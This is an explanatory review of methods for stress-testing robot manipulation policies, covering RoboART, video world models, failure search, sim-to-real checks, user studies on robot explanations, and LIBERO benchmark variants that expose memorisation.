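Simulating a new kitchen well enough for a camera-based policy can take months. RoboART, a Google DeepMind method presented in *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), avoids the simulator by editing photographs from the real robot. It predicts how much a change in the surroundings will reduce a policy's performance, without running the robot there.

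1. Choose the changes, such as blue light, a laptop on the table, or a person standing nearby.
2. Edit the photographs. The input is a set of pictures taken at the start of ordinary runs. For each one, an image generator produces four edited versions from a written request. A vision-language model picks the best, or discards all four if none shows the change properly.
3. Measure how unusual each edited picture is to the policy. A neural network turns a picture into a long list of numbers before it chooses an action. RoboART compares this list with the lists for ordinary pictures and takes the average distance to the few nearest ones.
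4. Set a threshold. If the policy normally succeeds 65% of the time, the threshold goes where about 35% of ordinary pictures lie above it.
5. Predict the success rate as the share of edited pictures that lie below the threshold.

In symbols, with $\phi(o)$ for the policy's internal list for picture $o$, and $N_k(o)$ for the $k$ nearest ordinary pictures, the distance and the prediction are

$$s(o)=\frac1k\sum_{o'\in N_k(o)}\left(1-\frac{\phi(o)\cdot\phi(o')}{\lVert\phi(o)\rVert\,\lVert\phi(o')\rVert}\right),\qquad \hat R_f=1-\frac{\#\{o\in S_f: s(o)>\eta\}}{\#S_f},$$

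where $S_f$ is the set of pictures edited to show change $f$ and $\eta$ is the threshold. If 90 out of 100 pictures of a raised table exceed the threshold, the predicted success rate is 10%.

The last step relies on an uncertain link between unusual pictures and failures. The policy may succeed on an unusual picture, and the 35% of ordinary pictures above the threshold may not be the ones on which it fails. Majumdar and colleagues present this link as a hypothesis and test it in more than 500 trials on a real arm, using two policies and twelve changes. Both policies grasped the requested object about 65% of the time under ordinary conditions.

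The predicted success rates differed from the measured ones by 0.10 on average for one policy and 0.19 for the other. The correlations between the predicted and actual rankings of the twelve changes were 0.8 and 0.7. RoboART correctly predicted that the height of the table would matter far more than a person standing close by, which would have been hard to guess. Changing the height by a few centimetres cut success from about 65% to about 10%, whereas the person made almost no difference.

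The paper describes both average errors as roughly within the noise of the measured rates, which come from about 20 trials each. That is fair for the first policy. But with 20 trials, chance alone produces an average error of at most about 0.09 in the measured rate. The second policy's average error is 0.19, so some of it probably comes from the predictions.

Majumdar and colleagues also retrained the first policy with about an hour of extra demonstrations under each of the three conditions that RoboART ranked as worst. Success rose two- to sevenfold in those conditions, and two- to fivefold under other colours of light and background for which they had collected no new demonstrations. They compared the retrained policy with the original, not with one given three hours of demonstrations from randomly chosen conditions. The results therefore show that the extra data helped, but not how much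 of the benefit came from choosing the conditions with RoboART.

This method cannot represent some changes correctly. Edited lighting does not move the shadows as real lighting would, and because RoboART edits each camera's picture separately, a new object can have different shapes in the overhead and wrist views. A change that does not show in the pictures, such as a heavier cup that looks the same, does not affect the prediction. RoboART also uses only the first picture of each run, so it can miss problems that begin later.

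Another limit for an inspector is that RoboART produces no rollout. It might predict that a dark desk will cause failures, but the cup engineer would have no trajectory to watch and no gap to measure. She could still use the prediction to choose which conditions to set up on the real robot or in a simulator, where she can see what goes wrong.

### Rollouts in a video world model

A video world model takes the current camera images and the robot's planned movements and generates a video of what would follow, which a person can watch. The policy then acts on the generated images, the model generates the next stretch of video, and the loop continues. The Gemini Robotics Team built such a model by fine-tuning Veo 2, a general video generator, on robot recordings to generate all four of the robot's camera views together.

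The world model was compared with reality in more than 1,600 trials on the physical robot. In the basic comparison, eight versions of a policy attempted the same 80 combinations of scene and instruction on the robot and in the model. Each generated run lasted eight seconds, and a person judged whether it had succeeded. The model ranked the eight versions accurately, and its success rates rose and fell with the real ones. But its rates were consistently lower, so an engineer could use them to choose between two versions but not to estimate how often either would succeed on the real robot.

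To score the ranking, the team uses the mean maximum rank violation. For each policy $i$, one finds the policies $j$ that the model puts on the wrong side of it and takes the largest real gap among them:

$$\text{MMRV}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j}\ \big|R_i-R_j\big|\cdot\mathbb 1[\text{model orders } i \text{ and } j \text{ wrongly}],$$

where $R_i$ is the real success rate. If two policies succeed in 60% and 50% of real runs and the model reverses them, the result is 0.10. Swapping two policies that are almost equally good costs almost nothing, which makes sense, because little depends on that choice.

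The team then edited the starting images to include things that were new to the policies, and built matching scenes on a real table to check the predictions. For the best policy, the model correctly predicted that extra soft toys would affect performance least, a coloured cloth more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up the most. The rank violation was 0.06 and the correlation was 0.86, though the correlation is based on only four conditions.

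The videos showed that in many of the failures with unfamiliar objects, the policy approached a familiar object instead. For example, when told to put a pink brush in a bowl, it approached a banana. This suggests adding training examples in which the familiar object is the wrong one.

They also used the model to look for unsafe behaviour that would be too dangerous to provoke on purpose. A language model kept only the invented scenes that contained a hazard and an ambiguous request, such as "pick up the bottle" when one of several bottles is unsafe to handle. It dropped explicitly dangerous requests, since a filter can refuse those without running the policy. Some of the unsafe behaviours found this way happened again when the team recreated the scenes physically. These examples show that the model can find real hazards, but not what share of the hazards it generates are real.

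The same robot movements can lead to several possible futures, but an ordinary run in a world model shows only one. If the arm drops an open bag of coffee beans from high above the table, for example, the beans may or may not spill. *STRESSDREAM* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) searches these futures for a bad one. Its world models turn random noise into video step by step, so when the robot's movements are fixed, the noise alone determines which future appears. The user describes an event, such as "the coffee beans spill". A vision-language model scores how well the video matches the description, and the program adjusts the noise to raise the score.

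Without a constraint, this search would soon produce nonsense, because almost any video becomes reachable once the noise stops resembling noise. Seo and colleagues therefore add a penalty that keeps the noise statistically ordinary. The single most probable noise is all zeros, but a random draw would never produce it, the same oddity as in the example with ten pushes. For their manipulation model, the noise consists of 57,600 numbers, and a random draw nearly always has a length very close to $\sqrt{57{,}600}=240$. The penalty keeps the search near that length rather than near zero, and discourages patterns among the numbers.

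The first test of whether the search reports failures that cannot happen used a toy car whose true behaviour was known, including a 20% chance at each step of steering the wrong way. With the penalty, the search found most of the possible failures and seldom reported impossible ones. Without the penalty, false reports became common.

They then collected 100 sequences of robot movements that had ended in failure and tested whether the world model would show the failures. Unsteered videos showed a failure for 54% of the sequences, and steered videos for 94%. All 100 had failed, so the 94% does not account for false alarms, and a program that always generated a spill would have scored 100%. Other examples are somewhat reassuring, because the search did not make sticky sweets fall out of an open bag or coffee beans out of a closed one. An engineer would want a false-alarm rate from a comparable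 number of movements known to be safe.

Seo and colleagues also used the search to retrain π0.5. They gave a successful demonstration one tenth of the normal weight if the search could turn it into a failure. Success rose from 39% to 71%, with 20 runs per task. This is indirect evidence that many of the generated failures pointed to real risks.

"Plausible" in this work means plausible according to the world model. A driving model whose training data contained no collisions could not generate one convincingly, even when the search steered it towards one. If the cup engineer's world model was trained without examples of liquid reaching a keyboard, its failure to show a spill is no evidence that the arm is safe. The search can also raise the score without meaningfully changing the video, because it optimises against an automated judge. It is also slow, since at three minutes per video, 10,000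 videos would take three weeks on one machine.

### Does the failure happen on the real robot?

Wan and colleagues say that a generated run preserves the outcome if it has the same result, success or failure, as the real run would have had. Matching success rates do not establish this. Suppose a policy succeeds in 60% of real tasks and 60% of generated ones. If the two sets of successes were independent, the outcomes would agree on only $0.6^2+0.4^2=52\%$ of tasks. That could be acceptable for ranking policies, but not for an inspector, who draws conclusions from individual runs, because nearly half of them would have the wrong outcome.

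The direct way to check the cases a search finds is to replay them on hardware. The best-documented early example is *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020), though its self-driving car and simulator are now old. The team built a detailed digital copy of a test track in California, where the simulated car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian crossed, hesitated and went on. A program sampled values for how long the pedestrian waited before setting off, how far he walked before hesitating, and how long he hesitated. It scored each run by how clearly the run met a safety rule. The team then picked representative safe and unsafe cases and repeated them on the track with the real car and a dummy.

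Of the cases that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track, including one in which the car hit the dummy. Of the cases that were safe in simulation, 93.3% were also safe on the track. The samples may have been small, since 5 out of 8 and 14 out of 15 would give these percentages. The car and pedestrian followed similar-looking paths in both settings, but the smallest distance between them, which determines whether a near miss becomes a collision, was different.

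Simulated failures were therefore worth testing on the track, where they were roughly nine times as likely to be unsafe as simulated successes. But 6.7% of the simulated successes were also unsafe on the track, and if the simulator labels most cases safe, these missed failures could outnumber the ones it catches. Suppose it labels 50 of 1,000 cases unsafe and 950 safe. At Fremont and colleagues' rates, about 31 of the first group and 63 of the second would be unsafe in reality, so the simulator would miss two thirds of the unsafe cases. This assumes that the cases they chose for the track represent the rest, which may not be true. Even so, an engineer who replays only the simulated failures can't learn how many real ones the simulator missed.

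More recent checks are encouraging but narrower. *RedVLA* tested real Franka arms on three simple tasks that the policies normally completed more than 90% of the time. With a knife laid on the target object, or cups standing in the arm's path, the arm picked up the knife or knocked over the cups in more than 80% of runs, with ten runs per task. The test scenes were built on the same principle as the simulated ones but didn't replicate particular scenes, so the results confirm the kind of failure but don't measure how often an individual simulated failure is genuine. Dawson and colleagues came closer to a replay when they reproduced predicted failures on a small real car.

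For the cup arm, the engineer could take ten layouts where the simulator shows the cup passing close to the laptop and ten where it shows a comfortable gap. She could then replace the laptop with a foam block and run each layout several times on the real arm, because the arm won't repeat itself exactly. She should record the gap each time and whether the cup touched the block. If the real gaps are consistently 2 cm smaller than the simulated ones, every simulated pass closer than 2 cm is a likely collision, and she can keep using the simulator with that correction. If the real gaps are scattered by 5 cm on either side of the simulated ones, she can't use the simulator to identify dangerous layouts and will have to test them on the desk.

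## Drawing conclusions from the examples

Suppose the engineer has 50 independent examples of the cup passing close to the laptop, and in 40 of them the mark is to the right of the laptop. She suspects the arm passes too close on that side because its elbow has little room there. Before claiming this, she has to check whether right-hand marks are unusually common among close passes, and then whether the elbow is the reason.

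### Comparing the examples with ordinary tasks

The figure of 40 out of 50 tells her little until she knows how often the mark is on the right in ordinary tasks. If $B$ is the behaviour and $F$ is a feature of the task, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(B\mid F)}{P(B)}=\frac{P(F\mid B)}{P(F)}.$$

If 80% of all tasks have the mark on the right, the ratio is 1 for both sides, and close passes have no connection with the side. If only half do, the ratio for the right is $0.8/0.5=1.6$. Close passes occur in 10% of ordinary runs, so they would occur in 16% of tasks with the mark on the right and 4% of those with it on the left. Close passes are then four times as likely on the right, but 84% of right-hand tasks still have none. Someone who had watched only the 50 examples could easily think that close passes were normal in right-hand tasks.

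These rates are approximate because posterior sampling favours the closest passes. The engineer can check them against counts from her 1,000 ordinary pilot runs.

The same arithmetic changes the interpretation of the most striking result in RoCUS. The formula-based arm controller reached fewer than 15% of its targets, and every success that Zhou and colleagues sampled was on the left of the table divider. Half of the targets were on each side, so even if every success was on the left, the controller reached fewer than 30% of the targets there. It did better on the left than on the right, but most runs on the left still failed. An explanation of the difference between the sides doesn't necessarily account for those failures.

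Small samples can also show patterns that are due to chance. Suppose the engineer has five examples and looks at ten unrelated features, each of which divides ordinary tasks in half. There is a 48% chance that all five examples agree on at least one feature by luck. Fifty successive samples from a Markov chain can be almost as misleading, since neighbouring samples resemble each other. Her best protection is to write the pattern down, draw new examples from independent starts, and check them for that pattern only.

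### Finding possible causes

In the arena, Zhou and colleagues looked for runs in which the robot stayed close to the straight line from start to goal. They drew the sampled paths over ordinary ones and coloured the floor to show where obstacles were more or less common than usual. They were surprised that the imitation-trained network's paths mostly went to the left and that the obstacles stood very close to them.

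The independent restarts that confirmed the preference for the left all used the same trained network, so they don't show where the preference came from. The sampled paths were also unusually straight, so they can't show how strong the preference is in ordinary runs. One way to measure that would be to run the network in each arena and in its mirror image, reflected across the line from start to goal. Over all these runs, a network without a preference would go left about as often as right.

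Zhou and colleagues attribute the preference to chance, either in producing the demonstrations or in training. These causes need different fixes. To tell them apart, one could train ten networks on the same demonstrations with different random seeds. If some prefer the right, the randomness of training is enough to decide the side. If all ten prefer the left, the demonstrations are the more likely cause, and adding a mirrored copy of each demonstration should remove the preference.

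They explain the closeness to obstacles by how they prepared the demonstrations. A random-tree planner produced jagged paths, and a smoothing program repeatedly moved each point to the midpoint of its two neighbours unless this caused a collision. This shortens the path, like pulling a string tight, until it lies against the corners of the obstacles. A network that imitates such paths will also pass close to the corners.

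This explanation is plausible, but the obstacle map is weaker evidence for it than it appears. A robot that goes nearly straight through a crowded arena will usually pass near something, whatever it learned from. The averages over ordinary runs are better evidence because nobody selected those runs for straightness. In an arena 2.4 units wide, the mean distance to the nearest obstacle was 0.262 for the network and 0.312 for the original planner. The network's smaller average fits the smoothing explanation, although the network also got stuck at obstacles in about 10% of runs, which could lower its average. One could test the explanation by training a new network on demonstrations that keep a minimum distance from obstacles and checking whether it still passes close to them.

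The formula-based controller had a different oddity, the extra obstacles at both ends of its corridor, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to a known "tail effect". Near an obstacle, the controller multiplies the part of the robot's velocity towards or away from the obstacle's centre by $1-1/\Gamma$, and the part along its surface by $1+1/\Gamma$. $\Gamma$ is 1 at the surface and grows with distance. These factors depend only on where the robot is, so they still bend its path after it has passed the obstacle and has a clear way ahead. With obstacles in the right places, this bending can hold the robot near the line. The mathematics makes this explanation credible, but the researchers did not test it by removing the tail effect and sampling again.

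### Changing the cause

People often accept a plausible explanation without testing it further. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, surveyed claims based on saliency maps about programs that had learned to act, mostly in video games. Of the 46 claims they found in 11 papers, only 3 came with further experimental evidence.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and a trained program can score well by opening a tunnel through the wall. People have famously inferred that the program learns to aim at tunnels, and the saliency map lights up at the tunnel. But when Atrey and colleagues moved the tunnel, the bright area did not reliably follow it, so the original map was poor evidence for that inference. The experiment doesn't rule the inference out, because they measured the map and not where the program sent the ball.

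They recommend stating a claim so that an experiment could refute it, by naming the feature, what the program has learned about it, and the behaviour that results. An example is "The arm avoids the place where the laptop stood in training, so its path will stay the same if the laptop moves 30 cm", which the engineer can test in an afternoon. "The laptop confuses the arm" is too vague, because almost any movement would be compatible with it.

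The RoCUS researchers changed a proposed cause and sampled again in only one case, the repair of the arm controller. Their original 10 cm margin around the divider's edges was half the length of the hand, so it allowed for the hand but not for the forearm and elbow. Widening it to 20 cm made the hand and the rest of the arm move in a wider arc, and the sampled successes no longer favoured the left.

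Zhou and colleagues don't give the new success rate. The balance between the sides can't replace it, because a controller that had got worse on the left would also produce a more balanced sample. Running 200 ordinary tasks on each side, before and after the change, would have measured each success rate to within about 7 percentage points.

Even a successful repair may not confirm the exact cause, because it may accidentally change other relevant things too. Atrey and colleagues call this kind of intervention "fat-hand". The wider margin is a mild example, since it gave the elbow more room but also changed the hand's whole route and its angle of approach to the target. A simulator can record which part of the arm touches the divider, so it would have been easy to check whether the elbow and forearm were catching on the right before the change and had stopped afterwards.

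The random-tree planner showed a similar difference between the sides on the arm. Its shortest hand paths went to targets on the left, some of which it could reach by moving every joint directly to its final angle, whereas every target on the right needed at least one intermediate pose. Zhou and colleagues attribute both biases to the way the arm is built, but the two controllers also shared the program that converts a hand position into joint angles, and it may have chosen more awkward poses on the right. The reinforcement-trained network, which moves the joints directly, reached both sides efficiently. Repeating the experiment with a different conversion program would show how much that program contributes.

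| Finding | Proposed cause | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The network in the arena prefers the left | Chance in the demonstrations or training | Inferred; restarts confirmed the pattern only |
| The same network passes close to obstacles | Smoothed demonstrations | Inferred |
| The formula-based controller's straightest arena paths have obstacles at both ends | Tail effect | Inferred from the formula |
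| The random tree's shortest arm movements go left | The arm's build | Inferred from the joint movements |
| The formula-based arm controller succeeds only on the left | Forearm or elbow catches on the divider | Tested by widening the margin; no new success rate |

The cause the researchers tested was also one of the easiest to change. A formula-based controller uses its margin on every run, so they could edit that one setting and see the result. A network's behaviour, however, comes from its training, so testing what causes it means training the network again.

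If the engineer deleted the cup arm's elbow from the simulator and ran the same policy, the close passes would probably remain, because the policy would still behave as it learned to when the elbow was there. She might then wrongly rule the elbow out. She should instead train several policies with the normal arm and several with an arm whose elbow has more room, using the same set of seeds for both. The elbow is probably responsible if the close passes on the right become rare only in the second group, and probably isn't if they appear with some seeds and not others in both groups.

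She should also keep the task distribution and the behaviour function the same when she samples again. With posterior sampling, she should fix $\sigma$ as well. Otherwise, the program will recalculate it from the new policy's runs and look for the closest tenth of them, so it will return "close" passes even if the closest are now 10 cm from the laptop. The rate among ordinary runs doesn't have this problem, and that is the rate that should fall.

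### Do examples help people predict a robot?

In RoCUS, the researchers who drew the conclusions had also set up the controllers. Zhou and colleagues write that their method helps people build better mental models of robots, but they report no user study and leave the design of an interface for other users to future work. The evidence on whether examples help people comes from research that used other ways of choosing them.

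An early method was HIGHLIGHTS, by Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, which summarises a program's behaviour with short clips of important moments. As *From Actions to Words* (2025) describes it, the importance of a state $s$ is

$$I(s)=\max_a Q^\pi(s,a)-\min_a Q^\pi(s,a),$$

where $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the total future reward that the program expects if it takes action $a$. A moment is important if a wrong action there would be costly. According to *I Don't Think So* (2021), experiments had shown that such summaries help people understand what a program can do. But it warns that two programs can look alike in their important moments even if one is much better overall.

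*Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) tested a similar idea with two simulated driving policies, one of which had trained for longer. The policies crashed about equally often, but the less trained one failed in some simple traffic situations. Each of the 60 participants saw both policies through ten critical states, a set of random states, or one minute of driving. They then looked at new traffic situations and said how likely they would be to take control. Only participants who had seen critical states were significantly more likely to take over from the less trained policy. Their trust ratings pointed the same way, but the difference was not significant.

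That supports choosing examples over watching whatever comes up. However, the people who saw critical states were less willing than the others to take control from either policy, so the examples may have made them too trusting of the worse one. In a separate experiment, 72 people judged a program that played the video game Pong. Seeing the program make a wrong move lowered their trust sharply, but leaving an important situation out of the examples had no clear effect. An engineer may also have trouble noticing what is missing from her sample.

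The best set of examples may not be the same for everybody. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, found that people work out a policy from examples in different ways in different contexts, and that choosing examples to suit the way they reason can improve their predictions. With several robots, the examples should show them together. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) tested two kinds of summary on 20 people. They answered questions about coordination better with the paper's own method than with a display of each robot's most likely sequence of tasks. According to the paper, those separate sequences may not be what the robots most often do together.

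Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, asked whether tests and feedback make examples more useful. They divided 204 people into three groups of 68. One group watched demonstrations chosen in advance. Another also took short tests and saw the correct answers. The third got further demonstrations and tests whenever they made a mistake. All the groups had the same median number of demonstrations and tests. The simulated robot moved through two simple grid worlds, weighing a penalty for each step against other rewards and penalties along the way.

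Afterwards, everyone predicted the robot's path in six new situations per world. Lee and colleagues measured regret, the reward that the predicted path would lose compared with the best one. Regret averaged 0.42 in the first group and 0.24 in the third, a 43% reduction. The second group averaged 0.29, which did not differ significantly from either of the others. Most of the benefit came from the harder of the two worlds.

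All three groups saw demonstrations, so the experiment can compare ways of teaching with examples but can't show how much better examples are than none. The participants also knew which features affected the robot's reward and only had to learn how much each one counted. An inspector has a harder job, because she doesn't know beforehand whether the laptop, the lamp or the elbow matters. The groups rated their own understanding about equally, although their predictions differed, so an inspector's feeling that she understands the arm is probably poor evidence that she does.

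*Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) built on this work by showing people mistakes. The study divided 39 participants into three groups. One group predicted the robot's path, another also explained their predictions, and the third saw a wrong path, explained the error and corrected it. Thirty participants came back for a second test about a day later. The results supported none of the study's six hypotheses. The abstract reports better retention in the groups that explained their reasoning or corrected errors, but the differences were not statistically significant. With between 8 and 12 people per group at the second test, the study is too small to show whether the method works.

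Written descriptions of failures are another kind of example, but people seem to overestimate how much these help them. In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026) recruited 112 people online and excluded 11. Each participant judged 16 household tasks from different combinations of success rates and failure descriptions, then watched a video of the robot's attempt. Most rated the failure descriptions as useful, but the only information that significantly improved their predictions was a success rate presented as the robot's own estimate for the task. With that estimate, they predicted correctly 61.9% of the time.

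The participants' predictions were no more accurate than always predicting success would have been, since the robots succeeded in about 66% of attempts. The study may understate people's ability, though, because Sheidlower and colleagues did not ask for a prediction directly. They counted agreement with "I am confident the robot will be able to successfully perform this task" as a prediction of success, and every other answer, including a neutral one, as a prediction of failure. A description of how a robot drops a can might also help someone predict how the robot will fail, which this measure doesn't capture.

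The cup engineer can check whether she has learned anything from her examples by predicting new runs. A colleague picks ten new layouts in which the cup passes within 3 cm of the laptop and ten in which it doesn't, and mixes them up. With twenty ordinary layouts, she could score about 90% by always predicting a comfortable gap, because close passes are rare. She writes down her prediction for each layout before she watches the run. If she were guessing, she would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time. If she scores near 10, she hasn't yet learned what distinguishes the close passes, even if her explanation seemed convincing.

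## Sampled examples compared with scripted test suites

Instead of sampling, the cup engineer could write a list of layouts, give each one a pass condition, and run the whole list whenever she changes the policy. One entry might put the laptop 20 cm to the left of the mark with a lamp behind it, and require the arm to set the cup down within 10 seconds without touching the laptop or the lamp. Scripted suites like this have advantages over sampled examples, but some of these advantages come from keeping the tasks fixed, which she can also do with sampled tasks.

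### The case for a fixed list

Every test in a scripted suite exists for a reason. If a customer once got coffee in her keyboard, an engineer can write a test with that layout, and a colleague who reads the test years later can find out what it protects against. A sampled task has no such reason until someone has studied it.

Writing a test makes the tester decide what counts as passing before seeing the run. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) describe a robot that poured ice from a cup into a sink, hesitated, put the cup on the table and tipped it over. Three of them watched the run; two considered it a failure and the third a success. The paper recommends that the person who designed the behaviour write the criteria and somebody else judge the runs, because this makes unclear wording easier to notice.

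A fixed list can also reveal unintended changes. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested a shirt-folding policy from a fixed set of starting arrangements, then tested it again after a reorganisation of their lab. From the four arrangements they repeated, the policy succeeded in 13 of 20 runs before the reorganisation and in none of 8 after it. If nothing relevant had changed, the chance that all 8 later runs would be among the 15 failures in the 28 runs would be about 0.2%. If they had used new random arrangements, they would also have had to check whether those were harder.

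Difficulty varied greatly between arrangements. Two shirt-folding policies succeeded in 72% and 80% of runs overall, but both always succeeded from three of the five arrangements and mostly failed from a fourth. Testing one policy more often from the easy arrangements could have produced a large but meaningless difference in success rates.

Fixed tasks also make comparisons more precise. Suppose the old cup policy passes 90 tasks out of 100 and a new one passes 94. If each policy ran its own random set of 100, the standard error of the difference is about 3.8 points, so the improvement could easily be chance. If both ran the same 100, and the new policy passed everything the old one did plus four more, the standard error is about 2 points. But the engineer gets the same benefit from 100 sampled tasks if she saves and reruns them.

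Regulators need tests that an outsider can read and repeat. The original 2020 version of UN Regulation No. 157, which covers cars that keep their own lane, prescribed such tests, including one in which another car cuts in and one in which an obstacle blocks the lane. A thousand sampled trajectories would be harder for a regulator to assess, because she would also have to judge the task distribution and the sampler that produced them.

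### What a fixed list misses

People can only write tests for situations they have thought of. Hangl, Stabinger and Piater (2017), in *Autonomous Skill-centric Testing using Deep Learning*, add that the experts who write robot tests are expensive and short of time, and their tests may be too loose or too strict. The cup arm's rule against touching the laptop is too loose to catch the close policy. A rule that the cup must follow a set path would be too strict, because it would fail a policy that found a better one.

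Software engineers partly remedy this by measuring how much of the program their tests run. A test suite has full branch coverage if it takes every decision in the code both ways. Fraser and Walkinshaw's *Behaviourally Adequate Software Testing* illustrates the weakness of this measure with a 12-line program that sorts people by body mass index. The program should classify anyone between 18.5 and 25 as normal, but a mistake in the code puts the upper limit at 21. Five tests cover every branch, and all five pass because none uses an index between 21 and 25. The program would still label someone with an index of 23.1 (1.80 m tall and 75 kg) as overweight.

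Coverage is even less useful for a learned policy. The program that runs a neural network does much the same multiplications and additions whatever the network has learned, so a single run of the cup arm may execute nearly all of its code. The wide policy and the close policy run the same code with different weights.

Fraser and Walkinshaw propose judging a test set by how well one could predict the program from it. The tester runs the set, fits a model $h$ to the results, and draws a second set of inputs from a fixed distribution $D$ to find out how often the model is wrong:

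$$\mathrm{error}_D(h)=\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[c(x)\neq h(x)\big],$$

where $c(x)$ stands for what the program really does with input $x$. If the error is small, the first set captured the program's behaviour adequately. This works for a network as well, because it uses only inputs and outputs, and it resembles the exercise in which the engineer predicted twenty new layouts. It also means that she needs a distribution to sample from even to judge a scripted suite. Fraser and Walkinshaw warn that both sets may miss a rare but important input, so they also require the tests to run all the code. For a network that extra requirement is nearly worthless, for the reason above.

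### Good scores on LIBERO

LIBERO, the set of simulated tabletop tasks on which Zhang and colleagues swapped objects, is the standard benchmark for vision-language-action policies. Many of them succeed in more than 95% of its runs. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO* (a different group from the RoCUS researchers), point out how little its tests differ from its training tasks. If $l$ is the instruction, $\mathcal W$ the surroundings, $\mathcal O$ the objects, $G$ the success test and $R_0$ the starting arrangement, a typical test task, marked with a prime, has

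$$l'=l,\quad \mathcal W'=\mathcal W,\quad \mathcal O'=\mathcal O,\quad G'=G,\quad R_0'\approx R_0.$$

Only the positions change, by amounts a person can hardly see. A policy can therefore score well by roughly repeating the movements it learned for each scene.

*LIBERO-PRO* changes the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instructions, the task or the surroundings. OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 all succeeded more than 90% of the time on the original tasks, but their success rates nearly collapsed when objects were moved or the task changed slightly, with some falling to zero. OpenVLA and π0 stopped succeeding once an object had moved by more than 0.2 distance units in the simulator, and π0.5 stopped at about 0.4. In one group of tasks with moved objects, π0.5 still succeeded in 38% of runs while the other two never did, a difference that the original benchmark doesn't show.

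The paper attributes the collapse to rote memorisation. A low score on moved objects could have other causes, such as an awkward reach, but some individual runs support the explanation. When the researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing, the arm still went to the bottle's usual place and closed on nothing. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", the arm still picked up the bottle.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten policies under seven kinds of change. The table below gives some of the policies' success rates in per cent. The last column comes from the final version of the suite, which contains 10,030 altered tasks.

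| Policy | Original tasks | Camera moved | Arm starts in another pose | Instruction reworded | Objects added or moved | Final suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 77.1 | 69.6 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 34.3 | 42.9 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 70.4 | 53.6 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 70.3 | 61.6 |
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 31.6 | 15.6 |

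An engineer who chose between π0 and π0-fast by their original scores would pick π0, which is 8.7 points ahead, but π0 is 8 points behind on the altered tasks. UniVLA also leads π0-fast on the original scores and trails it by an even larger margin on the altered tasks.

She shouldn't simply trust the new ranking instead. Some of the changes double the camera's distance from the scene, though Fei and colleagues describe the changes as modest. If a customer bolts the camera to the desk, a policy that fails when the camera moves may still work well there, and the scores for moved objects would be more useful to her.

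A policy can also score well under one kind of change for a bad reason. OpenVLA-OFT performed well when instructions were reworded, so Fei and colleagues tested it with no instruction. In the group of tasks where the robot picks up a named object, its success rate hardly changed. When they named a different object and changed the success test to match, the rate dropped almost to zero. The policy was largely ignoring its instructions in these tasks, as Zhang and colleagues also found.

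*LIBERO-MOR* (2026) measures each policy's drop from its own original score, which separates fragility from general weakness. An engineer also needs the success rate after the change, because the policy with the larger drop may still perform better. When objects were added or moved, UniVLA lost 60.9 points and OpenVLA lost only 44.9, but UniVLA still succeeded slightly more often.

### Training towards the suite

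Once developers know the tests, they can train on tasks that resemble them. Fei and colleagues used their task-generating program to produce more than 20,000 successful runs and trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on them. Its overall score on the altered suite rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. The score rose from 55.6% to 92.8% on tasks with the camera moved, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% on tasks with the arm starting in a different pose.

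The improvement is real and would help a customer with a badly mounted camera. But the same program generated the training and test tasks, so the new score is weaker evidence about changes that the program doesn't make. The suite's official rule, which *StarVLA-α* (2026) followed, is to train only on the original LIBERO data. Under that rule, the score measures how well a policy handles changes it wasn't trained for, so an engineer needs to know what a policy was trained on before interpreting its published score.

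Scores have risen quickly. In *RoboSeed*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on LIBERO that succeeded in 96.75% of the original tests and, with no further training, in 80.03% of the 10,030 altered ones. They warn that the overall figure counts every variant equally, so kinds of change with more variants affect it more. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% overall and 98.2% on the original tasks. Its policy succeeded 96.2% of the time with a new starting pose, but 60.9% with the camera moved. The policy that Fei and colleagues trained on generated runs had nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses, so an engineer choosing between the two has to look at the separate scores.

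The altered benchmarks are scripted too, so these results don't show that sampling is better than scripting. People chose the seven kinds of change, a program filled in the details, and Fei and colleagues then froze the resulting list. The results show that LIBERO was too narrow, but not that a sampler would have found the same weaknesses. A sampler that drew its tasks from LIBERO's narrow distribution would have found very few of them.

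### Asking for a different object

In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) investigated a clear case of good scores hiding bad behaviour, to which the same caution applies. They used LIBERO's ten grocery scenes, in which the robot has to put one named item into a basket. The scene and the robot's starting position stayed the same, and only the name in the instruction changed, for example from ketchup to milk. The new item was always visible, within reach and present in the training data. They recorded which item the arm made a committed attempt to reach or handle.

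| Policy | Success with the usual instruction | Went for the usual item after the change | Went for the requested item |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 98.2% | 86.5% | 13.0% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 98.5% | 96.5% | 1.3% |
| FastWAM | 100.0% | 98.3% | 0.5% |
| LingBot-VA | 99.6% | 96.3% | 1.8% |

FastWAM and LingBot-VA are world-action models, policies that also learn to predict how the scene will change. That extra training evidently didn't solve the problem. In six scenes on a real robot, π0.5 went for the usual item in 80.8% of runs and GR00T N1.7 in 94.2%.

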